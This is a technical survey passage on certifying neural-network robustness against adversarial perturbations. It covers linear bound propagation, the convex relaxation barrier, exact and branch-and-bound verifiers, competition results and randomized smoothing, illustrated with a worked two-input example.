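None of these records belongs to a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Transformers rely on dot-product self-attention, which is not Lipschitz. A self-attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, compares them in pairs by multiplying their coordinates, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. The weights come from the comparisons, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

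Two tokens with one coordinate each can show the effect. Suppose the first is 0, the second is t, and every learned weight in the layer is 1. The first token's output is then t/2, and it changes at a rate of 1/2 + t²/4 as that token moves slightly away from 0. The rate is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every t, even though the function is smooth. If the inputs stay within fixed limits, as pixel values do, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

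Brau and colleagues describe several repairs. One replaces the product with a negative squared distance, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows the general layout of modern transformers but leaves out attention. It combines information from different parts of an image by shifting some of the feature maps by one position, which rearranges the numbers and so preserves their Euclidean length exactly.

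## How verifiers bound or enumerate the kinks

A Lipschitz certificate reduces a network to one number, which is usually far too large if the network wasn't trained for certification. A verifier takes the trained weights as they are. For one input and one radius, it works out which ReLU units can switch inside the ball, then approximates or enumerates only those. At (0.8, 0.8) in the running example, the exact Lipschitz constant certifies 0.8, while a bound of this kind that takes little compute can certify the full 1.131. At (−0.8, −0.8), though, the same bound certifies less than the Lipschitz constant does, and in deep networks its shortfall can be large.

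### Units that cannot switch

In the first layer, a unit's input sum is z = w·x + b, with weights w and constant b. Within an L2 ball of radius r, z moves by at most r‖w‖₂ in either direction, which gives its exact range [l, u].

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) sorts units by the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on each unit's input z over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the unit is on throughout the ball and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout and outputs 0. In both cases the unit is linear on the ball, because its kink lies outside. Only when l < 0 < u do the bounds leave open whether the unit stays on, stays off or switches within the ball.

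If no unit is undecided, the whole network is linear on the ball, and one formula gives its smallest margin there. In the running example, f(x) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), the unit's sum at the input (0.8, −0.5) is 1.3. Its weights (1, −1) have length √2, so the unit stays on for every radius below 1.3/√2 ≈ 0.919. On a ball of such a radius r, f = x1, which falls by at most r from 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8, which equals r*.

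### The triangle relaxation

Between l and u, the graph of an undecided unit consists of two straight pieces, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both pieces is the triangle with these three corners. A verifier can replace the equation y = ReLU(z) with the weaker requirement that (z, y) lie in the triangle. This allows some outputs that the unit cannot produce, so the bound may be too pessimistic, but it is still sound.

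The top edge of the triangle is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u):

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

To the left of zero, ReLU is flat while this line rises, so the gap between them grows with z. To the right, ReLU has slope 1 and the line has the smaller slope u/(u − l), so the gap shrinks. The gap is therefore largest at the kink itself, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

For the range [−1, 1] this is 0.5, and for [−0.1, 1] it is only 0.09. A unit that can barely switch costs little.

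Below the graph there is a choice. Every line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, since αz is at most 0 for negative z and at most z for positive z. To bound a score from below, the verifier replaces each undecided unit that raises the score by such a lower line, and each one that reduces the score by the top edge. Everything is then linear. Working back from the output to the input, the verifier obtains a single linear function g·x + h that never exceeds the score on the ball. Its minimum over a ball of radius r around x₀ is

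g·x₀ + h − r‖g‖₂,

and if that is positive for every rival class, the radius is certified. Repeating the calculation for other radii finds the largest one that passes.

Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin algorithm uses the slope α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the top edge. A later method, CROWN, chooses the slope separately for each unit, and its successor α-CROWN tunes all the slopes by gradient ascent. The certificate stays sound during tuning because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

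### Choosing the slope in the running example

The input (0.8, 0.8) lies on the kink, so the unit is undecided for every positive radius. Replacing ReLU(x1 − x2) by α(x1 − x2) gives

f ≥ αx1 + (1 − α)x2.

The right-hand side equals 0.8 at the input, and its gradient (α, 1 − α) has length √(α² + (1 − α)²). On a ball of radius r, therefore,

f ≥ 0.8 − r√(α² + (1 − α)²).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the square root is 1 and the certified radius is 0.8, the same as with the exact Lipschitz constant. With α = 1/2, the square root is 1/√2 and the certified radius is 0.8√2 ≈ 1.131, which is the true radius r*. At (0.8, 0.3), the best slope is α = 8/11, which also certifies the true radius, 0.854.

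From inside class 0 the verifier needs an upper bound on f, so it has to use the top edge. At (−0.8, −0.8) the unit's range is [−√2·r, √2·r], and the top edge gives

f ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + r/√2.

The last term is the gap at the kink. The first term can rise by another r/√2 within the ball, so f is at most −0.8 + √2·r, and the certified radius is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566. Dividing the score by the exact Lipschitz constant gives the true radius, 0.8.

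| Input | Class | Radius with L = 1 | Radius with the triangle, best slope | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 1.131 | 1.131 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| (0.8, −0.5) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.8, −0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.566 | 0.8 |

Neither certificate is better everywhere. Both are sound, so a user can run both and keep the larger radius.

### Why this luck does not carry over to deep networks

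The triangle relaxation works so well for inputs in class 1 because class 0 is a convex set. The lower bound is zero along a straight line through the corner, with all of class 0 on one side. Changing α rotates this line until it is perpendicular to the direction from the corner to the input. A deep network's boundary can bend both ways, in which case no single line fits it this way.

The relaxation also treats each unit separately, so it misses cancellations. Suppose a network subtracts one unit's output from that of an identical unit, so the difference is always zero. If their common input ranges over [−1, 1], the relaxation allows one unit to output 0 at the kink while the other outputs 0.5, so the resulting bounds on the difference are −0.5 and 0.5.

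Such errors carry into later layers. To find l and u for a deeper unit, the verifier bounds that unit's input sum the same way it bounds the network's output. If the difference above feeds into another ReLU, the verifier assigns that unit the range [−0.5, 0.5] and relaxes it too, although its input never changes. Overestimated ranges make triangles larger and turn fixed units into undecided ones, and the effect accumulates with depth. A larger radius has the same effect, because more units can switch.

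Weng and colleagues measured how far their certified radii fell short of the true minimum on networks small enough for Reluplex, the exact verifier that Carlini and colleagues had used in 2017. The radii were between a third and a half of the true minimum, and the algorithms ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. On networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units, they computed a bound in tens of seconds on one processor core. The radii were usually within about 10 per cent of those from linear-programming methods, which were at least 33 times slower. At the time, this made certificates practical for networks that exact verifiers could not handle.

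### The convex relaxation barrier

If the fast methods lose a factor of 2 or 3, using the same triangles more carefully might recover it. In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by computing the best result any such method could reach.

Salman and colleagues began by proving that, for ReLU networks, many published verifiers can't give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the tightest triangle for every unit, solved exactly. Some of these verifiers relax the original minimisation. Others solve its dual, a maximisation problem in which every candidate solution gives a valid lower bound. Finding the tightest l and u for each hidden unit requires two further linear programs. Salman and colleagues ran these on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 processor-years in total.

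The improvement was small. On ten MNIST images, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified L∞ radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest adversarial change found by projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient while staying inside the L∞ ball. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap could exist because PGD found larger changes than were needed to fool the network.

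A second experiment separates the two, using the whole MNIST test set and adding an exact solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives percentage error rates for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. An image counts as an error if the network misclassifies it, either unchanged or after some change within the L∞ radius.

| Training | L∞ radius | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Error range from exact solver | Upper bound, best triangles |
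|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 |
| Adversarial (on PGD examples) | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 |
| For verification | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved that at most 34.37 per cent of images are errors, while the best triangle relaxation could only prove an upper bound of 61.59 per cent. At least 27 percentage points of the second bound therefore come from the looseness of the relaxation rather than the network's vulnerability. Because the last network was trained to minimise a bound from the same family of relaxations, the solver finished on every image and the triangle bound came within 3 percentage points of the exact error rate.

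The barrier applies only to methods that relax one unit at a time. A verifier can get past it by relaxing several units together, adding constraints that link them, or splitting the problem into cases. Salman and colleagues excluded the semidefinite method of the time from their framework because it does not relax units one at a time. Later verifiers have used all three approaches.

### Why L2 balls are harder for linear bounds

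All these measurements used the L∞ norm, under which an attacker may change every pixel by the full amount. Under the L2 norm, a large change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. Separate ranges for each unit cannot express this constraint. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, trace the problem to the box that ordinary bound propagation puts around the L2 ball. The smallest box that contains a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre. The bounds can therefore be too loose by a factor of up to √n, about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image.

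Their two-dimensional example is the function −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on the unit disc. The top edge for each unit gives ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ (xᵢ + 1)/2, and adding the two gives the lower bound −(x1 + x2)/2 − 1. The constant −1 is needed only at corners of the square such as (1, −1), which lie outside the disc. On the disc, −1/√2 is enough. This raises the bound's minimum over the disc from −1.707 to −1.414, the function's true minimum there.

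SDP-CROWN does this for whole layers. It takes the slopes g from ordinary bound propagation and recomputes the constant h for the ball. Consider one layer of ReLUs on a ball of radius ρ around x̂, with output weights c. The verifier needs an h such that c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h on the ball. Take the difference c·ReLU(x) − g·x and add the term (λ/2)(‖x − x̂‖₂² − ρ²), with λ > 0. This term is never positive inside the ball, so the minimum of the sum over all x is a valid h. The added term is a sum over coordinates, which means that each coordinate has its own small minimisation problem. Solving them gives

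h = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ ], where φᵢ = min{cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0}.

Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so software can tune λ together with the slopes. Chiu and colleagues derive the formula from a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknowns form a matrix that can represent products of pairs of units. Solving such a program in full requires about n² unknowns for a layer of n units, and the running time grows with the cube of the size. SDP-CROWN instead adds one number per layer. The resulting h is the best possible for a single layer and a ball centred at zero. No such theorem exists for deep networks, where the evidence is experimental.

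The largest network they tested has 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 units, and classifies CIFAR-10 images. They tried to verify 200 images at an L2 radius of 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Method | Verified accuracy (per cent) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5 | 47 s |
| β-CROWN, which also splits units into cases | 5 | 289 s |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5 | negligible |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5 | 73 s |
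| Upper limit from PGD | 72.5 | – |

A simple Lipschitz bound beat much more elaborate verifiers here, but Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which gave it an advantage. The 63.5 per cent therefore does not apply to ordinary networks. The comparison also helps show how much of the gap between certified accuracy and the attack's upper limit is due to a loose bound. The Lipschitz bound fell 25 points short of that limit, and SDP-CROWN proved that at least 16 of those points were looseness by showing that the images concerned are robust.

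On the six CIFAR-10 networks in the study, the share of images SDP-CROWN verified was 4.5 to 10 points below the upper limit set by the attack. It did worse on a small MNIST network at radius 1, where it verified 32.5 per cent of images, compared with 36 to 41 per cent for branch-and-bound methods and 53 per cent for a full semidefinite program. The full program came within one point of the attack's limit but took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN's advantage is greatest on networks too large for the full program.

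### Exact verification is NP-complete

A complete verifier has to settle every undecided unit that matters. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, proved that this verification problem is NP-complete. The easy part of the proof is showing that a claimed violation can be checked quickly. If the claim states which units are on and which are off, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can check it.

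Encoding 3-SAT is enough to show that verification can encode any problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 0 when at least one part is true and 1 when none is. For each input x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 forces x to be true or false. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms 0. A fast general verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, quickly.

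Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a certified radius within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one, where n is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9. The theorem covers changes measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. It is a worst-case result, so it does not predict how a verifier will do on a particular trained network.

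### Splitting the undecided units

One exact method hands the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 these constraints force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. If a may take any value from 0 to 1, they describe exactly the triangle. The solver starts from that relaxation and restores the whole-number requirement step by step, so tight ranges [l, u] shorten the search. For an L2 ball, the solver must also support a quadratic input constraint.

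Branch and bound applies the same idea with software made for neural networks. The verifier computes a relaxed bound for the whole ball. If the bound is not positive, it picks an undecided unit and splits the ball into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off. The chosen unit is linear on each part, and the other bounds usually tighten too. A part with a positive bound needs no further splitting, and once every part has one, the whole ball is certified. The search stops if it finds a real adversarial example, so the same procedure can also serve as an attack. With k undecided units there may be 2ᵏ parts, although a good bound removes most of them early.

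In the running example, one split is enough. In the ball of radius r around (−0.8, −0.8), f equals x1 on one half and x2 on the other. Neither coordinate can exceed −0.8 + r, so the certified radius rises from 0.566 to the true value of 0.8.

At (0.8, 0.8) the verifier also has to use the fact that it is looking at only half the ball. On the half where x1 ≥ x2, f equals x1. Over the full ball x1 can fall to 0.8 − r, which would certify only 0.8. But for any β ≥ 0, the condition x1 ≥ x2 gives

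x1 ≥ x1 − β(x1 − x2) = (1 − β)x1 + βx2,

and β = 1/2 certifies 1.131 again. The other half works in the same way. The method β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to every split and tunes it by gradient ascent. This keeps the information from the split without a separate linear program for each part.

### Growing a ball through the linear regions

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, presents GeoCert, an algorithm that enumerates linear regions outwards from the input without needing a preset radius. It starts with the region that contains the input and computes the distance from the input to each of the region's flat sides, and to the decision boundary if that crosses the region. For the L2 norm, each distance is a small convex optimisation problem. The algorithm adds these distances to a list and takes the smallest one remaining. If that distance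 is to a side, the algorithm repeats these steps for the region beyond it. If it is to the decision boundary, it equals r*.

The algorithm finds the nearest boundary point because it searches in order of distance. A straight line from the input to that point, which is at distance r*, crosses only sides closer than r*, so the algorithm opens every region along the line before it reaches distance r*. If the search stops early, the distance of the nearest entry still in the list is a valid certified radius.

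At (0.8, 0.3) the unit is on. The list contains the diagonal kink, at distance 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, and the boundary piece x1 = 0, whose nearest point is the origin, at distance 0.854. The algorithm crosses the diagonal first, finds the other boundary piece, also at distance 0.854, and returns that value.

GeoCert accounts for boundary corners exactly because it measures the distance to each actual piece of the boundary, not to the plane extending it. Its weakness is the number of regions it may have to open. Each undecided unit's kink can divide the ball further, and GeoCert must open every region it reaches before r*, even where the margin is large and a rough bound would be enough. Branch and bound can rule out many regions at once.

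### How far exact methods reach in 2026

Exact verifiers have improved a great deal. The standard test is ACAS Xu, which consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 units. The first attempts with Reluplex took seconds to days per query, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that in July 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds each.

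The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned slopes, branch and bound and extra linking constraints, and runs on a graphics processor. In the main track it left 208 of 3,373 cases unanswered and got one wrong, together 6.2 per cent. Results vary widely within that total, and almost a third of the cases concern two tiny networks that classify sentences.

| Benchmark | Network | Cases | Not solved by the winner (per cent) |
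|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 units | 186 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 128 hidden units | 1,080 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 parameters | 100 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers | 7 layers of 250 units | 180 | 15.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 20.0 |
| Certifiably trained image classifiers | 7-layer convolutional networks | 60 | 36.7 |
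| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its cases include changes to a single pixel, which leave few units undecided. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet four verifiers decided all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables each.

The organisers of the image benchmarks also selected hard cases. For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet they removed images that plain bound propagation could verify, and the certifiably trained set includes cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The failure rates therefore do not apply to ordinary test images. They also do not apply to L2 balls, because the image-robustness cases that Ladner and colleagues describe limit the change to each pixel separately. In the experiments of Chiu and colleagues, β-CROWN took about 300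 seconds per image on the larger of two convolutional MNIST networks and verified none at an L2 radius of 0.3, although a simple Lipschitz bound verified 77 per cent.

### What easy verification costs in accuracy

Training can make verification easier by minimising an upper bound on the worst error within a ball around each training image, rather than the error on the image itself. The bound is computed with a relaxation, and training then finds weights for which that relaxation is tight, typically with few undecided units in each ball. Having few undecided units makes the network close to linear within the ball, which limits what it can fit.

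Training a network for verification can add little test error when the radius is small. In the MNIST experiments of Salman and colleagues, it added about 2 percentage points for the two-layer network at an L∞ radius of 0.1, and it made the network actually more robust than adversarial training did. Test error rose steeply at larger radii, to 15.72 per cent at 0.2 and 39.22 per cent at 0.3. These networks are very small, and larger ones can do better.

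A tighter relaxation does not always train a better network, because training can shape a network so that a loose bound is good enough. Salman and colleagues cite interval bound propagation as an example. It tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit, and its bounds are often looser than the triangle's, but with careful tuning it produced some of the best verified accuracies of its time.

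The competition's certifiably trained networks show the state of this method in 2026. They were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss from an attack with the loss from interval bounds. The figures are percentages over all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and L∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
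| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95 per cent accuracy. Verification does not account for all of the difference, because the best ordinary classifiers use other architectures and adversarial training lowers accuracy even without a proof. The certificates are not comparable with those for LipNeXt, whose smallest certified L2 radius is 36/255. An L∞ ball of radius 2/255 contains the L2 ball of the same radius, so each certificate also holds for L2, but only at 2/255.

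At 2/255 the wide CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower. This doesn't show that it is less robust, because α,β-CROWN timed out on some images. If all of those images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent robust accuracy and the standard one 72.6 per cent, so the wide network may well be the more robust of the two.

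## How randomized smoothing replaces the kinks, and what it leaves uncertified

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, one that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't need to bound or list the kinks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certified radius that most later work uses. Their proof needs no information about the weights or the architecture, so it applied to an ImageNet classifier that no verifier of the time could handle. However, each certificate takes thousands of passes through the network, has a small chance of being wrong, and does not cover the original network.

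### From votes to a radius

The network that votes is the base classifier. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier most often gives to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is then constant within the L2 radius

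R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). A vote share pA of 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ, and a share of 0.99 gives 2.33σ.

For a deep network nobody can compute pA exactly, so the certifier estimates it by sampling:

1. It runs the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
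2. It draws a much larger fresh set, 100,000 copies in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, and counts the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count it computes a lower confidence bound on pA, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, it returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

The samples in step 2 have to be fresh because a class that won the first count may have won partly by luck. Step 4 assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class receives all the remaining votes.

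### Why the kinks no longer matter

Let h(x) be 1 where the base classifier returns class A and 0 elsewhere, and let p(x) be the average of h(x + ε) over the noise. The function h jumps at the decision boundary, but p is smooth. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use a formula for its gradient known as Stein's lemma:

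∇p(x) = E[(ε/σ²) · h(x + ε)].

The right-hand side contains the base classifier's labels but not its gradient, so the network's lack of a gradient at a kink does not matter.

The same formula limits how steep p can be. In the direction of a unit vector u, the slope of p is the expected value of (u·ε)/σ², counting only the noise that produces a vote for A. For a given vote share p, this is largest when the votes come from the noise with the largest u·ε, which means that the base classifier's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to u. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)), called the probit of the vote share, is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). It is therefore at most 1/σ, whatever the base network:

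|Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂/σ.

A change δ lowers the top class's probit by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises any other class's by at most the same amount, so the two cannot meet before ‖δ‖₂ reaches the certified radius R. R is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, but this constant comes from the noise, so nobody has to estimate it from the weights. The bound holds even for a network with self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant of its own.

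### The running example, smoothed

With σ = 0.5 and the network f(x) = max(x1, x2), a noisy copy of (0.8, 0.8) gets class 0 only if both coordinates fall to zero or below. Each does so with probability Φ(−1.6) ≈ 0.0548, and both do with probability about 0.003. So pA ≈ 0.997, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.747 ≈ 1.374.

The smoothed classifier's true radius is also computable here. Its decision boundary is the set of points where class 0 gets exactly half the votes:

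Φ(−2x1) · Φ(−2x2) = 1/2.

This is a smooth curve. Far from the origin, it runs close to the old edges x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Near the origin, it rounds off their corner by passing through the region previously assigned to class 0, and it crosses the diagonal at (−0.273, −0.273). That crossing is the boundary point nearest to (0.8, 0.8), at a distance of 1.517.

The values 1.517 and the earlier r* of 1.131 are for different classifiers, so the increase does not show that smoothing made the network more robust. Smoothing rounded the corner by giving part of class 0's region to class 1, and inputs deep in class 0 are now closer to the boundary.

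| Input | Class | r* of the base network | Smoothed: certified radius | Smoothed: true radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 1.131 | 1.374 | 1.517 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 1 | 0.854 | 1.085 | 1.197 |
| (0.8, −0.5) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| (−0.8, −0.8) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.622 | 0.744 |

Whether the new boundary is better depends on where the correct labels change, which the noise does not affect.

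The certificate applies only if the deployed system classifies by the vote, so it is no use to someone who runs the base network alone. For example, the origin lies 1.131 from (0.8, 0.8), inside the certified radius of 1.374. The smoothed classifier gives the origin class 1, because class 0 gets only a quarter of the votes there, but the base network gives it class 0.

### Tight for the votes, loose for the network

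Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius, R, is the largest that can be certified from σ and the vote shares pA and pB alone. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same pA and pB at x, but its smoothed version gives a different label after the change. With two classes, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. If the base classifier is linear, smoothing doesn't change its labels, and R equals the true distance to the boundary.

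A ReLU network is seldom the worst case. At (0.8, 0.8), the worst case is a straight boundary perpendicular to the diagonal, 1.374 from the input, which would also give class 1 a vote share of 0.997. The network's class 0 region is a quarter of the plane rather than half, so class 0 gains votes more slowly as the input moves towards it, and the label lasts until 1.517. The formula for R gives the same value in both cases, so the corner still leaves the certificate 9 per cent short, although smoothing has removed it from the boundary. At (0.8, −0.5), near a long flat edge, the shortfall is only 4 per cent.

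The size of this loss is hard to establish for real networks. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent gap between the certified robustness of smoothed classifiers and their robustness in tests. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that attacks do succeed outside the certified ball. However, a failed attack is weak evidence that an input is robust.

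### The ceiling that sampling imposes

Suppose all N noisy copies vote for the same class. If the true vote share were p, this would happen with probability p^N, so the best lower bound at confidence 1 − α is the p that solves p^N = α. The certified radius can then never exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

This applies even to a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. The table gives the ceiling for α = 0.001. Its last column shows the radius the running example would get at (0.8, 0.8) if the votes split as expected, for instance 3 out of 1,000 against.

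| Noisy copies N | Ceiling in units of σ | Ceiling for σ = 0.5 | Radius at (0.8, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.232 | 1.113 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 1.599 | 1.284 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.906 | 1.345 |
| no limit | none | none | 1.374 |

Going from 10,000 noisy copies to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than a fifth, and certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000. This ceiling causes a sudden drop in published results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 35.3 per cent at a radius of 0.75 and zero at 1.0, with N = 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25. The ceiling for those settings is 0.80, so the zero does not show that the images are vulnerable at 1.0.

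The error probability α applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates may, on average, have too large a radius, even if the noise is truly Gaussian and the arithmetic is exact.

Giving all the remaining votes to one rival also makes the certified radius smaller than necessary when there are many classes. If pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, the simplified procedure abstains, while the full formula certifies a radius of 0.36σ. But the full formula requires bounds that hold for every class at once. The standard correction divides α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues merge the rarely chosen classes into groups and divide α by the number of groups instead, which keeps the guarantee and gives tighter bounds.

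Ordinary predictions need sampling too, though much less of it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image and 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 noisy copies. With 100 copies, the vote was so close that the software abstained on 12 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent with 10,000 copies. Within the certified ball, an attacker cannot change the smoothed classifier's true answer, but can make the software abstain often by altering the image to bring the vote close to a tie.

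### High dimensions and other norms

The base classifier has to withstand more noise as the number of input coordinates d grows, even though d does not appear in the formula for R. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, that is about 14, while the certified radius is below 1.

Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image's width and height double and the classifier first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, it can take twice the noise and produce the same votes, so the certified radius doubles. But the larger image has four times as many values, so the radius allows the same typical change per value. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates a general limit that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. For any continuous noise distribution that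 is symmetric about zero, the certified L2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share pA of the noise. If the total length of noise a classifier can withstand stays fixed as d grows, the certified radius must shrink.

The L∞ norm is a harder case. The corners of a box are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so an L2 radius R guarantees only an L∞ radius of R/√d. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, and an L2 radius of 1 guarantees less than one of a colour value's 255 steps. Changing the noise does not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent noise in each coordinate, the largest certifiable Lp radius falls in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) or faster when p > 2. For L∞ this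 is 1/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves up to a constant factor, while noise drawn uniformly from an L∞ ball does worse.

### Using more than the vote shares

Since R is the largest radius that can be proved from the two vote shares, proving a larger one requires more information about the base network. One way to get it is to count votes under a second noise distribution as well, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*. This rules out base classifiers that match the first count but not the second.

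In the running example, the straight boundary that makes 1.374 the limit at (0.8, 0.8) would give class 0 a vote share of 8.5 per cent under noise with σ = 1, but the network gives it only 4.5 per cent. A certifier with the vote counts at both noise levels can therefore exclude the straight boundary and certify a radius above 1.374 for the classifier smoothed at σ = 0.5. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, their method can certify an L2 radius that grows in proportion to √d. In his thesis, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (2023), Li says this refutes the common belief that black-box certification is intrinsically loose. The refutation depends on those assumptions, and the method still uses nothing from inside the network.

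Delattre and colleagues derive a radius that also uses the Lipschitz constant of the base network. They argue this is reasonable because networks trained on noisy images tend to become smoother near the data. Their radius requires a proven bound on that constant, so it brings back the difficulty of proving bounds on the network, which smoothing had avoided.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which is to approximate the network. It replaces everything before the last layer with a linear approximation at the input, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and samples from that distribution instead of running the network on noisy images. The paper reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, its confidence bound applies to the top class's share under the approximate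 distribution, not to that class's share of the network's actual votes.

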